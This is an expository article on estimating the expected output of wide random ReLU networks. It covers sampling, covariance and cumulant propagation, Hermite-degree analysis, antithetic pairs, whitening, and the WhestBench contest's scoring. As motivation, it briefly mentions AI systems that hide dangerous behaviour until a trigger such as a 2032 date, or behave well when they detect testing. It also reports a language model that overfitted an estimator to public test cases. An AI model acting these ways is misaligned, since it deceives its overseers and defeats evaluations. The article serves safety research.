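# Variance Reduction and Hybrid Estimators for the Expected Output of a Neural Network

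## The average output of a network and two ways to estimate it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Many questions about a network concern an average over its possible inputs, such as its average error on a task or the fraction of inputs for which it produces an output it shouldn't. The usual way to estimate such an average is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results, which is called Monte Carlo estimation. The alternative is to calculate from the weights how the network transforms the whole distribution of inputs, without running it on any particular one. There are also intermediate approaches, including variance reduction, which gets more accuracy out of each sampled input, and hybrid estimators, which combine samples with a calculation.

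Most of the careful comparisons use very simple networks with random weights. Nobody needs to know the average output of such a network, but these networks are easy to define exactly and to generate in bulk.

### The network and the target

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) repeats two operations. It multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The nonlinear function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For an input $x$ with $n$ entries,

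$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(\ell)}), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L.$$

Each entry is a neuron. Its value is called the pre-activation before the ReLU and the activation after it. The width $n$ is the number of neurons per layer, and the depth $L$ is the number of hidden layers.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study networks of this form with one more matrix multiplication after the last ReLU. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that also worked with the competition platform AIcrowd to set up WhestBench, a 2026 contest for estimators of this kind. The contest drops the last matrix, so entrants estimate the mean activations of the final layer. ARC says in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*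 that this change makes "essentially no difference". The contest networks have width 256, with 8 hidden layers at first and 32 later.

The weights are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and variance $2/n$. This is He initialisation, named after Kaiming He and introduced in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). Image models with more than about eight layers had trouble converging when their starting weights had a fixed standard deviation such as 0.01, and the new scaling let a 30-layer model converge. ReLU discards half the mean square of a symmetric input, so pre-activations with mean square $q$ become activations with mean square $q/2$. The next layer adds up $n$ of these with weights of variance $2/n$, which gives a mean square of $n \times (2/n) \times q/2 = q$. On average, the signal's mean square therefore neither shrinks nor grows with depth.

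The inputs are standard normal: $n$ independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_n)}\left[M_\theta(X)\right],$$

where $M_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. That's one mean per output neuron.

This average is over the inputs to one particular network, with its weights fixed, and the goal is to estimate that network's means. Physicists call this a quenched average, while an annealed average runs over the weights as well. With the extra matrix at the end, the annealed average of every output is zero, because a weight in that matrix is as likely to be negative as positive. Most of the theory of wide random networks, as Wu and colleagues point out, fixes the input and varies the weights, so it doesn't directly give the means of a particular network. Researchers average over networks only when scoring an estimator, to combine its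 squared errors on many networks into a single figure.

### Plain Monte Carlo

Write $f$ for the function that one output neuron computes. Plain Monte Carlo draws $N$ independent inputs, runs each through the network, and returns

$$\hat{\mu}_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} f\left(X^{(r)}\right).$$

The standard measure of an estimator's quality is its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between estimate and truth. It has exactly two parts:

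$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathrm{variance} + \mathrm{bias}^2.$$

Variance measures how much the estimate scatters from one repetition to the next, and bias is the error that would remain after averaging over endless repetitions. Plain Monte Carlo has no bias, since each sampled output has the right expectation, and its variance is $\mathrm{Var}(f(X))/N$ because independent errors partly cancel. The lecture notes *Monte Carlo error I* give a short proof. The MSE therefore falls as $1/N$ and the typical error as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so one more correct decimal digit requires a hundred times as many samples.

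The $1/N$ rate is slow, but it doesn't depend on the number of inputs to the network. It also holds for trained networks, because the argument doesn't require random weights. The sample variance of the $N$ outputs, divided by $N$, estimates the MSE, so the same samples also provide an error bar. A calculation from the weights doesn't provide one. The true means of these networks have no closed form, so the reference values used to judge other methods come from plain Monte Carlo with many samples. Wu and colleagues used $2^{34}$ samples, about 17 billion, to get theirs.

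### Calculating the mean from the weights

Analytic estimators (their developers also say "heuristic" or "mechanistic") start from a fact about a single neuron. If a pre-activation is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its mean after the ReLU is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)] = \mu\,\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. When $\mu$ is far above zero the ReLU hardly ever acts and the result is close to $\mu$. When $\mu$ is far below zero the result is close to zero. At $\mu = 0$ it is $0.399\,\sigma$. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, trace the formula's use in neural networks to a 1999 paper by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton.

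In the first layer, each pre-activation is a weighted sum of normal inputs, so it is exactly normal, with mean zero and variance equal to the sum of its squared weights. The formula therefore gives every first-layer mean exactly. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) derives the exact mean and variance of the output for any multivariate normal input.

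For deeper networks, Wright and colleagues describe a procedure that goes through the layers in turn:

1. Carry the mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ through the weights, which turns them into $W\mu$ and $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are.
2. Pretend that the pre-activations are jointly normal with that mean and covariance.
3. Compute the mean and covariance after the ReLU under that pretence, and go on to the next layer.

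This method is called covariance propagation. Step 2 is inexact. From the second layer on, a pre-activation is a weighted sum of rectified variables, each of which is zero about half the time. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this sum approaches a normal distribution as the width grows, but it is not exactly normal at finite width.

For example, suppose a second-layer neuron receives $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal inputs. This $z$ has mean 0 and variance 0.682, so the normal formula gives a mean activation of $0.399 \times \sqrt{0.682} = 0.329$. The true value is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi}) = 0.282$. The estimate is 17% too high because $z$ is exactly zero when both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, and a normal distribution has no such spike.

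The calculation is deterministic, so it has no variance and its MSE is all squared bias, about 0.0022 here. Repeating the calculation can't lower this bias floor. Plain Monte Carlo on the same neuron has an MSE of $0.261/N$, which matches the floor at about 117 samples and keeps falling as $N$ grows.

At width 256 the departure from normality is much milder, though it grows with depth. In *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, the WhestBench contestant pscamillo (2026) ran covariance propagation on 100 of the contest's 32-layer networks and found that it overestimated the final means by a nearly constant proportion. The best single correction factor averaged 0.9916. Across the layers, the factor fell from 1.000 to about 0.992, while the excess kurtosis of the pre-activations (a measure of how heavy their tails are relative to a normal distribution)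 rose from 0 to 0.40.

The error accumulates in the layers before the last ReLU. pscamillo tested whether the last ReLU was averaging over a distribution of the wrong shape, and ruled that out as the cause. By the last layer, a typical pre-activation has a mean about 3.2 standard deviations from zero, where the ReLU is nearly a straight line and the shape hardly matters. Multiplying the final estimates by the constant cut the MSE from $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$, so this one scale factor accounted for roughly 70% of the error. pscamillo also tried several corrections that take little compute, but none could remove the rest.

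The more systematic remedy is to drop the assumption that the distributions are normal. Cumulants are a sequence of summary statistics that starts with the means (order 1) and the covariances (order 2). Cumulants of order 3 and above are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from normality. Cumulant propagation carries cumulants up to a chosen order $K$ from layer to layer, and covariance propagation is the case $K = 2$. Raising $K$ takes more compute and, in networks that are wide enough for their depth, lowers the bias floor.

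### Why ARC wants to beat sampling

ARC is interested in rare harmful behaviour. If an AI system does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it, and the Monte Carlo estimate of its probability will be exactly zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, add that such outputs can become much more likely once a system receives inputs unlike those in its tests. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A capable enough system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well during the test.

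A calculation from the weights might avoid this problem, because it doesn't need to come across the bad input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a toy example in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around $10^{18}$ runs to observe it once. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results. ARC conjectures that a method that works from the weights can always at least match sampling, given suitable information about the network's structure. ARC has started with random networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares them to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder inductive step.

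### Hermite degrees

Whether sampling is hard to beat depends a good deal on how well the sampling is done, and there is a convenient way to see where its error comes from. It uses the Hermite polynomials, which begin

$$\mathrm{He}_0(z) = 1, \quad \mathrm{He}_1(z) = z, \quad \mathrm{He}_2(z) = z^2 - 1, \quad \mathrm{He}_3(z) = z^3 - 3z.$$

When $z$ is standard normal, any two of these are uncorrelated. Dividing $\mathrm{He}_k$ by $\sqrt{k!}$ gives a version $h_k$ with mean square 1, and any function $f$ with finite variance under the normal distribution has an expansion

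$$f(z) = c_0 + c_1 h_1(z) + c_2 h_2(z) + \cdots, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f] = c_0, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(f) = c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \cdots$$

The constant $c_0$ is the mean we want to estimate. The other terms contribute noise, whose variance is the sum of the contributions from each degree, with no cross terms.

A ReLU neuron with a standard normal pre-activation has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.399$ and mean square $1/2$, so its variance is $1/2 - 1/(2\pi) = 0.341$. *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022) lists the Hermite coefficients of ReLU in full. The degree-1 coefficient is $c_1 = 1/2$, the coefficients at odd degrees from 3 up are zero, and those at even degrees shrink rapidly. The higher odd coefficients are zero because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z/2 + |z|/2$, so the odd part of the function is a straight line and the kink at zero is entirely in the even part.

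| Degree | Variance it carries | Share of the total | Variance left without this degree and those below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 73.3% | 0.0908 |
| 2 | 0.0796 | 23.3% | 0.0113 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 1.9% | 0.0046 |
| 6 | 0.0020 | 0.6% | 0.0026 |
| 8 and above | 0.0026 | 0.8% | 0 |

With 1,000 samples, plain Monte Carlo estimates this neuron's mean with a typical error of 0.018, or nearly 5%. Almost all of that error comes from the two simplest components. The degree-1 error arises when the sampled inputs happen to average slightly above or below zero, and the degree-2 error arises when they are slightly too spread out or too bunched up. Removing the degree-1 error alone would cut the variance by a factor of 3.75. Removing both would cut it by a factor of 30, from 0.341 to 0.011.

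A whole network has $n$ inputs instead of one, but the split works the same way. Its degree-$k$ part consists of products of Hermite polynomials in different inputs whose degrees add up to $k$, so that $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 - 1$ both have degree 2. What changes is how much variance each degree carries. A formula for pairs of inputs gives a way to work that out. If two standard normal variables have correlation $\rho$, the covariance of their ReLUs is

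$$c_1^2\rho + c_2^2\rho^2 + c_4^2\rho^4 + \cdots = 0.250\,\rho + 0.080\,\rho^2 + 0.007\,\rho^4 + \cdots,$$

an expansion that appears, for instance, in *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024). In a very wide random network, two inputs with correlation $\rho$ produce pre-activations whose similarity at the next layer is a fixed function of $\rho$, namely twice the mean product of the two ReLUs. Applying that function once per hidden layer and collecting the powers of $\rho$ gives the shares. With one hidden layer they match the single neuron's: 73% at degree 1, 23% at degree 2 and 3% above. With two hidden layers they are about 60%, 27% and 13%, and the odd degrees from 3 up are no longer empty. With three, degree 1 is down to about half. So depth moves the noise towards higher degrees, where it is harder to remove.

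The same series explains a shortcut that Wu and colleagues take in covariance propagation, an analytic method. They keep only the degree-1 term for the covariance between different neurons. Two different neurons in a layer typically have a correlation of around $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is $1/16$ at width 256. If their pre-activations have mean zero, the degree-1 term is then about 0.016 and the degree-2 term about 0.0003. For a neuron's own variance, $\rho$ is 1, so powers of $\rho$ don't shrink the higher-degree terms, and Wu and colleagues compute the variance exactly.

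Each standard improvement on plain Monte Carlo can be read as removing the sampling error from some of these degrees. Running the network on both $x$ and $-x$ for every sampled input removes the error from all odd degrees, because odd polynomials change sign when their input does. Adjusting a mean-zero set of inputs until their empirical covariance is exactly the identity removes the error from degree 2. Control variates subtract a simpler function whose mean is known, which removes whatever degrees that function shares with the network.

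## How to compare estimators at equal compute

A fair test gives each estimator the same compute and compares their MSEs. Removing the sampling error from a Hermite degree is therefore only worthwhile if it lowers the MSE more than using the same compute to draw more samples. For example, an antithetic pair takes two forward passes, one on $x$ and one on $-x$, so its average must have a lower MSE than the average of two independent samples.

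### Variance times cost

Suppose a sampler has variance $V$ per sample and each sample costs $c$ FLOPs. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.) A budget of $C$ FLOPs pays for $N = C/c$ samples, so

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{V}{N} = \frac{Vc}{C}.$$

Of two unbiased samplers, the one with the smaller product $Vc$ therefore has the lower variance at equal compute. Halving the variance per sample gains nothing if each sample takes twice the compute. When the samples depend on each other, as antithetic pairs do, $V$ stands for $N$ times the variance of their average. Hammersley and Handscomb proposed this product as the measure of a Monte Carlo method's efficiency in 1964, and Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators*, supported it with a limit theorem for large compute budgets.

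Reducing the compute per sample is as good as reducing the variance. WhestBench contestant amalgonim (2026) reports one gain of each kind in *Three levers that work, a budget argument that was wrong*. A better choice of input points cut the variance by a factor of 1.73, and switching the weights from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers halved the compute that the contest counted per sample.

A biased estimator also has a bias floor, equal to its squared bias $b^2$:

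$$\mathrm{MSE} = b^2 + \frac{Vc}{C}.$$

When one estimator is biased, the ranking can depend on the compute budget $C$. If an estimator with bias $b$ has product $V_2c_2$ and an unbiased one has a larger product $V_1c_1$, the biased one has lower mean squared error only when $C$ is below $(V_1c_1 - V_2c_2)/b^2$.

*Where the closure family's floor actually is* (amalgonim) isolates the bias that comes from treating pre-activations as normally distributed. amalgonim ran about 4.2 million inputs through each of eight 32-layer contest networks, measured the mean and standard deviation of every final pre-activation, and put them into the ReLU formula for a normal distribution. The resulting MSE was $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ from averaging the outputs of the same runs. The measured means and standard deviations were almost exact, so nearly all of the formula's error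 was bias, and measuring them more precisely would not have helped.

### Variance-normalised MSE

Wu and colleagues divide the MSE by the variance of a single forward pass. Plain Monte Carlo with $N$ samples then scores exactly $1/N$, so the reciprocal of any estimator's score is the number of plain Monte Carlo samples that would give the same MSE. One can then compare that number with the number of samples that plain Monte Carlo could draw using the same compute.

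AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* reports that covariance propagation on WhestBench's 8-layer networks has an MSE of about $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ and uses about 404 million FLOPs. The final activations of these networks have an average variance of about 0.18, according to AIcrowd's *How Ground Truth Is Generated*. Dividing the MSE by this variance gives a normalised MSE of about $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$, so the estimate is about as accurate as the mean of 4,900 plain samples. A forward pass needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or $8 \times 2 \times 256^2 \approx 1.05$ million FLOPs, so 404 million FLOPs are enough for only about 385 samples. At equal compute, the MSE of plain Monte Carlo is therefore about 13 times that of covariance propagation.

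Normalising matters most when the networks differ. The variance at 32 layers is only about 0.04, so plain sampling needs about 4,000 samples there to reach the same raw MSE that takes 18,000 samples at 8 layers.

A FLOP count depends on which operations are included. Cumulant tensors are symmetric, so a straightforward program computes many entries more than once. Wu and colleagues leave these redundant operations out of their counts, although their code still performs them. Their algorithms also spend most of their running time on operations that make up a small part of the count. Their comparisons therefore apply to an optimised implementation that does not yet exist.

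### How WhestBench works

A WhestBench entry is a Python program that receives a network's weights and a FLOP budget and returns an estimate of every neuron's mean activation. Only the estimates for the final layer count towards the ranking. Entrants may use sampling, direct calculation or both, though the Alignment Research Center said at the start that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

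The reference means use a billion plain samples per network. AIcrowd estimates that the noise in the reference adds about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ to the MSE on the 8-layer networks, which is far below the error of any ordinary entry.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width × hidden layers | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
| FLOP budget per network | $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ | $2^{41} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{12}$ |
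| Plain samples the budget buys | about 64,850 | about 64,850 | 65,536 |

The last row counts two FLOPs per weight and ignores smaller costs, such as generating the random inputs. It shows that the budget has grown about as fast as the networks. It is also consistent with AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), which puts the compute used for the reference at about 15,000 times an entrant's budget.

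Variations on sampling tended to do best in Phase 1, so Phase 2 uses a wider and shallower network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that this shape should make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

A library called flopscope replaces NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, and adds up the FLOPs of every call. In Phase 1, entrants could also compute outside flopscope, but each second of doing so added $10^{11}$ FLOPs to their total. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes an entry in which this time was 0.37% of the running time but 12% of the total compute. Phase 2 forbids computation outside flopscope, so the total is just the FLOPs that flopscope counts. In both phases, if an entry goes over budget on a network, its prediction there is replaced with all zeros and it gets no discount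 for saving compute.

AIcrowd removed some entries from the Phase 1 leaderboard in its final rescore, and an entrant disclosed that another entry was invalid, so not every score that appeared there is evidence about a method.

### Why the sample count cancels

The score for each network is

$$\mathrm{score} = \mathrm{MSE} \times \max\left(0.1, \frac{C}{B}\right),$$

where $C$ is the compute used and $B$ is the budget. The leaderboard shows the average over networks, and lower is better. An entry that uses 30% of the budget has its MSE multiplied by 0.3. Using less than 10% earns no further discount.

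Now put in an unbiased sampler with $N$ samples. As long as it uses at least 10% of the budget,

$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{V}{N} \times \frac{cN}{B} = \frac{Vc}{B}.$$

The sample count cancels because ten times as many samples give a tenth of the error and ten times the multiplier. Below 10%, the score is $0.1\,V/N$, so drawing more samples still helps. Above 10%, the score depends only on $Vc$, so it measures the efficiency that Hammersley and Handscomb proposed.

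Other estimators behave differently:

- With a squared bias $b^2$, the score is $Vc/B + b^2C/B$. This grows with $C$, so the best choice is to use exactly 10% of the budget.
- With a fixed cost $a$ before the first sample, as in a hybrid that starts with an analytic calculation, the score is $\frac{Vc}{B} \times \frac{C}{C-a}$. This falls as $C$ grows, so the best choice is to use the whole budget.
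- With both, the best $C$ is $a + \sqrt{Vca}/b$, if that lies between 10% and 100% of the budget.

A purely analytic estimator that uses less than 10% of the compute budget scores $b^2/10$. For covariance propagation on the 8-layer networks, that is $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$, while plain Monte Carlo scores about $0.18/64{,}850 = 2.8 \times 10^{-6}$. Plain Monte Carlo therefore gets the better score, even though covariance propagation is 13 times better at equal compute. This happens because covariance propagation uses less than 1% of the budget and can't use the rest to become more accurate. To beat sampling in this contest, a method must still be more accurate than sampling when both use a tenth of the budget, which is about 6,500 samples.

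### Does the error really fall as 1/N?

The cancellation assumes that a sampler's MSE is $V/N$, with no bias floor. Many entries add approximate corrections to their samples, which can introduce bias, so this assumption needs checking. jamesrahenry reports a test in which a contestant ran one such sampler at four sample counts on the same 97 networks.

| Samples $N$ | MSE | $N$ × MSE |
|---|---|---|
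| 4,096 | $5.46 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0224 |
| 8,192 | $2.67 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0219 |
| 16,384 | $1.50 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0246 |
| 32,768 | $7.09 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0232 |

The last column would be constant under an exact $1/N$ law. Each MSE has a standard error of about 11%. Fitting $\mathrm{MSE} = F + kN^{-\alpha}$ gave an exponent $\alpha$ of 1.039, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.840 to 1.240. The floor $F$ was consistent with zero and below $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$, but it could still be up to a fifth of the last MSE, so the test rules out only a large bias.

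In a second test, amalgonim used the contest's own grader to score four submissions of one sampler. The submissions used 10%, 44%, 69% and 94% of the budget and scored $(3.09, 3.42, 2.92, 2.88) \times 10^{-7}$, respectively. The fitted exponent was $1.01 \pm 0.03$.

One apparent exception is *Compute-Aware Randomized QMC for Deep ReLU Mean Estimation* (Kiraz, 2026), which studied a quasi-Monte Carlo sampler over 28 submissions and settled on 20,000 points. Doubling this to 40,000 cut the MSE by 42%, rather than the 50% predicted by the $1/N$ law, and so made the score 15% worse. jamesrahenry takes this as evidence that the best sample count is in the middle of the range. That may be right, but a 15% difference isn't far outside the noise in these scores.

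### The sampling plateau

Since the sample count cancels, plain Monte Carlo has a single score for each network shape, which contestants call the sampling plateau. *A calibrated account of the sampling plateau, plus two negative results* predicts it for Phase 1 from a measured variance of 0.0405 per sample. A forward pass costs $32 \times 2 \times 256^2 \approx 4.19$ million FLOPs, so

$$\frac{Vc}{B} = \frac{0.0405 \times 4.19 \times 10^6}{2.72 \times 10^{11}} = 6.24 \times 10^{-7}.$$

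The observed value, from a plain Monte Carlo run that the grader makes for comparison, is $6.47 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 3.7% higher. Dividing this value by an entry's score gives the entry's efficiency relative to plain sampling. amalgonim's best sampler scored $2.09 \times 10^{-7}$, so it is 3.09 times as efficient.

The forum post *A bet on a floor, filed before the reveal* uses this arithmetic to predict that no unbiased estimator can score much below $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ on new networks. The figure is based on a variance of about 0.012 per antithetic pair, measured after the contestants had tried many ways to lower it. The organisers agreed that plain Monte Carlo has a plateau, but replied that the argument doesn't limit analytic estimators, which have no sample count to cancel, or hybrids with fixed compute. It isn't a firm limit on unbiased samplers either, because the plateau depends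 on the particular sampler's $Vc$, and a better sampler has a lower $Vc$. For example, amalgonim's unbiased sampler has a public score 43% below the predicted floor.

### How much bias a variance saving can afford

Many proposed improvements reduce the variance by introducing a small bias. Suppose a change lowers the variance by a fraction $s$ at the same cost and adds squared bias $b^2$. It lowers the MSE only if

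$$(1-s)\frac{Vc}{C} + b^2 < \frac{Vc}{C}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad b^2 < s \times \text{(MSE before the change)}.$$

The contestant who ran the four-point test used this as a quick filter. At the full Phase 1 budget the sampler's MSE was about $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$, so a 3.2% reduction in variance would lower the MSE only if the squared bias stayed below $8.9 \times 10^{-9}$. For a 0.33% reduction, the limit was $9.0 \times 10^{-10}$. The first limit corresponds to a typical bias of less than 0.0001 per neuron, in networks whose activations have a root mean square of about 1. One candidate cut the variance to 0.564 of the baseline, but its squared bias was about 2,000 times the limit for that reduction.

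The allowable squared bias is proportional to the MSE, so it shrinks as the compute budget grows. At a tenth of the budget, the same 3.2% saving could offset ten times as much squared bias.

Applying the rule requires a measurement of $b^2$, and this is easy to get wrong. Run the estimator three times on each network with independent samples. Let $M_1$ be the average MSE of a single run and $M_3$ the MSE of the three runs' average. Then $M_1 = b^2 + \sigma^2$ and $M_3 = b^2 + \sigma^2/3$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one run, so

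$$b^2 = \tfrac{3}{2}M_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}M_1.$$

The same contestant at first used $M_3$ as the squared bias. This counted a third of the variance as bias and reversed the conclusion about at least one candidate.

### Measurement traps

**Shared random draws.** A reference made from $M$ plain samples has its own error. If plain Monte Carlo uses $N$ separate samples, its measured MSE averages $V/N + V/M$. If its $N$ samples are among the $M$ in the reference, the average is $V/N - V/M$, which is zero when $N = M$. Giving both random number generators the same seed can cause this by accident.

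Optimising against a fixed reference has a similar effect. trim_qewas (2026), in *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class*, adjusted a network's weights by gradient descent to find what made an analytic estimator inaccurate. The error fell to $2.6 \times 10^{-14}$ when measured against the reference sample used in the search, but it was $7.1 \times 10^{-9}$, about 270,000 times larger, when measured against fresh samples.

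Comparing estimators at a single sample count can't separate variance from bias, or show whether the error falls faster than $1/N$, a rate that is part of the appeal of quasi-Monte Carlo. It can also mislead about how much a method helps, because the gain can depend on the sample count. In trim_qewas's hybrid, adding the analytic part improved on sampling alone by a factor of 4.24 at the starting sample budget, 1.47 with 8 times as many samples, and 1.09 with 64 times as many.

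Even three counts may not be enough. In the four-point test, the first three points were compatible with bias floors of 1.1, 4.4 or $6.0 \times 10^{-7}$, depending on the formula fitted to them. amalgonim got an exponent of 0.89 from three local runs, concluded that extra samples would hurt the score, and built an estimator that used only 10% of the budget. The grader's results later showed that the budget hardly mattered.

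Comparing estimators on too few networks is unreliable because the errors of a deep network's 256 output neurons mostly move together. amalgonim measured the participation ratio of the final activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, at about 2.9. For plain Monte Carlo, this makes the MSE measured on one network uncertain by about $\sqrt{2/2.9} = 83\%$. With 100 networks the uncertainty is still about 8%, before allowing for differences between the networks. amalgonim also estimated the standard error of the public score at 8%, larger than most of the score differences that contestants were acting on.

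Small tests can even produce impossible results. With four networks and four seeds, amalgonim found that antithetic pairs were 0.45 times as efficient as independent samples. The true figure can't be below 0.5, which is the efficiency when $f(x)$ and $f(-x)$ are always equal and the second run is wasted. Comparing two estimators on the same networks removes some of the noise, but the results also depend on the choice of input points. In another entrant's experiment, reported by jamesrahenry, rotating a fixed set of points to ten different orientations changed the MSE on a single network by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4. The entrant who ran that experiment later used 400 networks with 16 rotations each, and kept half of the networks untouched for the final check.

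An estimator tuned on the public networks can overfit to them. One team saved compute by skipping neurons with small activations. Thresholds that skipped slightly more neurons improved the results on the development networks but worsened them on 24 new ones. Another contestant had a language model improve an estimator automatically, and a second model found that the first had fitted the estimator to the public test cases. AIcrowd therefore decides the final prizes on new networks generated from a private seed.

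## Antithetic pairs, whitening and exact first-layer averages

The simplest ways to reduce the variance change only the inputs. Antithetic pairing and whitening each take a few lines of code. Pairing removes the sampling error from every odd Hermite degree, and whitening removes it from degree 2.

### Antithetic pairs

Hammersley and Morton (1956), in *A new Monte Carlo technique*, proposed sampling in pairs whose errors tend to cancel. For a network with standard normal inputs, the method draws an input $x$, runs the network on both $x$ and $-x$, and averages the two outputs. The average is unbiased because the input distribution is symmetric about zero, so $-x$ has the same distribution as $x$.

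Any function is the sum of an even part, which is the same at $x$ and $-x$, and an odd part, which changes sign. In the pair's average the odd part cancels completely:

$$\frac{f(x) + f(-x)}{2} = f_{\text{even}}(x).$$

If the even and odd parts have variances $V_{\text{even}}$ and $V_{\text{odd}}$, the pair's average has variance $V_{\text{even}}$. The average of two independent samples, which also takes two forward passes, has variance $(V_{\text{even}} + V_{\text{odd}})/2$. Pairing therefore gives a lower variance only if the odd part accounts for more than half of the total variance. The textbook chapter *Variance reduction* gives the equivalent condition that the outputs at $x$ and $-x$ must be negatively correlated.

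For a single ReLU neuron the condition holds comfortably. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = |z|$, the pair's average is $|z|/2$, and for a standard normal $z$ its variance is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\right) = 0.091.$$

The average of two independent samples has variance $0.341/2 = 0.170$, so pairing is 1.88 times as efficient.

Pairing also halves the first layer's work, which saves 1.6% of the total compute in a 32-layer network. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z$, the first-layer activations for $-x$ follow from those for $x$ by a subtraction, without a second matrix multiplication. From the second layer on, the two inputs need separate calculations.

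Pairing does harm when the function is mostly even, as with $f(x) = x^2$, and can do harm when another method has already removed the odd part. For example, in a network with one hidden layer, degree 1 is the only odd degree with any variance, and shifting the sampled inputs so that they average exactly zero removes that variance without a second run. Pairing can also reduce the benefit of a lattice, a set of evenly spread points.

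### Whitening

A set of antithetic pairs has an average of exactly zero, but its covariance is still slightly wrong. Some directions have too much spread, some have too little, and some inputs are accidentally correlated. Whitening corrects this with one linear transformation of the whole set. With $m$ pairs:

1. Draw $m$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$.
2. Compute their Gram matrix, $G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_r x_r x_r^\top$, which would be the identity if the sample were perfect.
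3. Find the Cholesky factor of $G$, the lower-triangular matrix $L$ with $G = LL^\top$.
4. Replace each $x_r$ by $\tilde{x}_r = L^{-1}x_r$.
5. Run the network on every $\tilde{x}_r$ and $-\tilde{x}_r$, and average the outputs.

The new inputs have exactly the right covariance, because

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_r \tilde{x}_r\tilde{x}_r^\top = L^{-1}GL^{-\top} = I.$$

The sample average of every polynomial of degree 2 or less is now exact. *Monte Carlo integration, quadratic resampling, and asset pricing* (Barraquand, 1995) proved this for an early version of the method.

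A network is not a polynomial of degree 2, so moving the inputs could in principle make the rest of its error worse. Liu (2025), in *Asymptotic universal moment matching properties of normal distributions*, showed that for normal inputs this doesn't happen when the sample is large. For a standard normal $X$, the variance of the estimate approaches

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(f) - \big\|\mathbb{E}[Xf(X)]\big\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|\mathbb{E}\big[(XX^\top - I)f(X)\big]\Big\|_F^2\right),$$

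where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The two subtracted terms are exactly the variances at degrees 1 and 2, and the higher degrees stay as they were. The result covers functions with kinks, including ReLU networks. Liu also proved that, among continuous distributions with a differentiable density, only normal ones have this guarantee. Antithetic pairing has no such guarantee even for normal inputs.

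Whitening takes very little compute. Replacing the first weight matrix with $W^{(1)}L^{-1}$ avoids transforming each input separately. *Private-Safe Structural Monte Carlo for Wide Random ReLU MLPs*, a write-up of a WhestBench entry, points out that $x$ and $-x$ contribute equally to the Gram matrix, so it can be computed from one input in each pair. Computing it this way takes as many operations as mirroring saves in the first layer.

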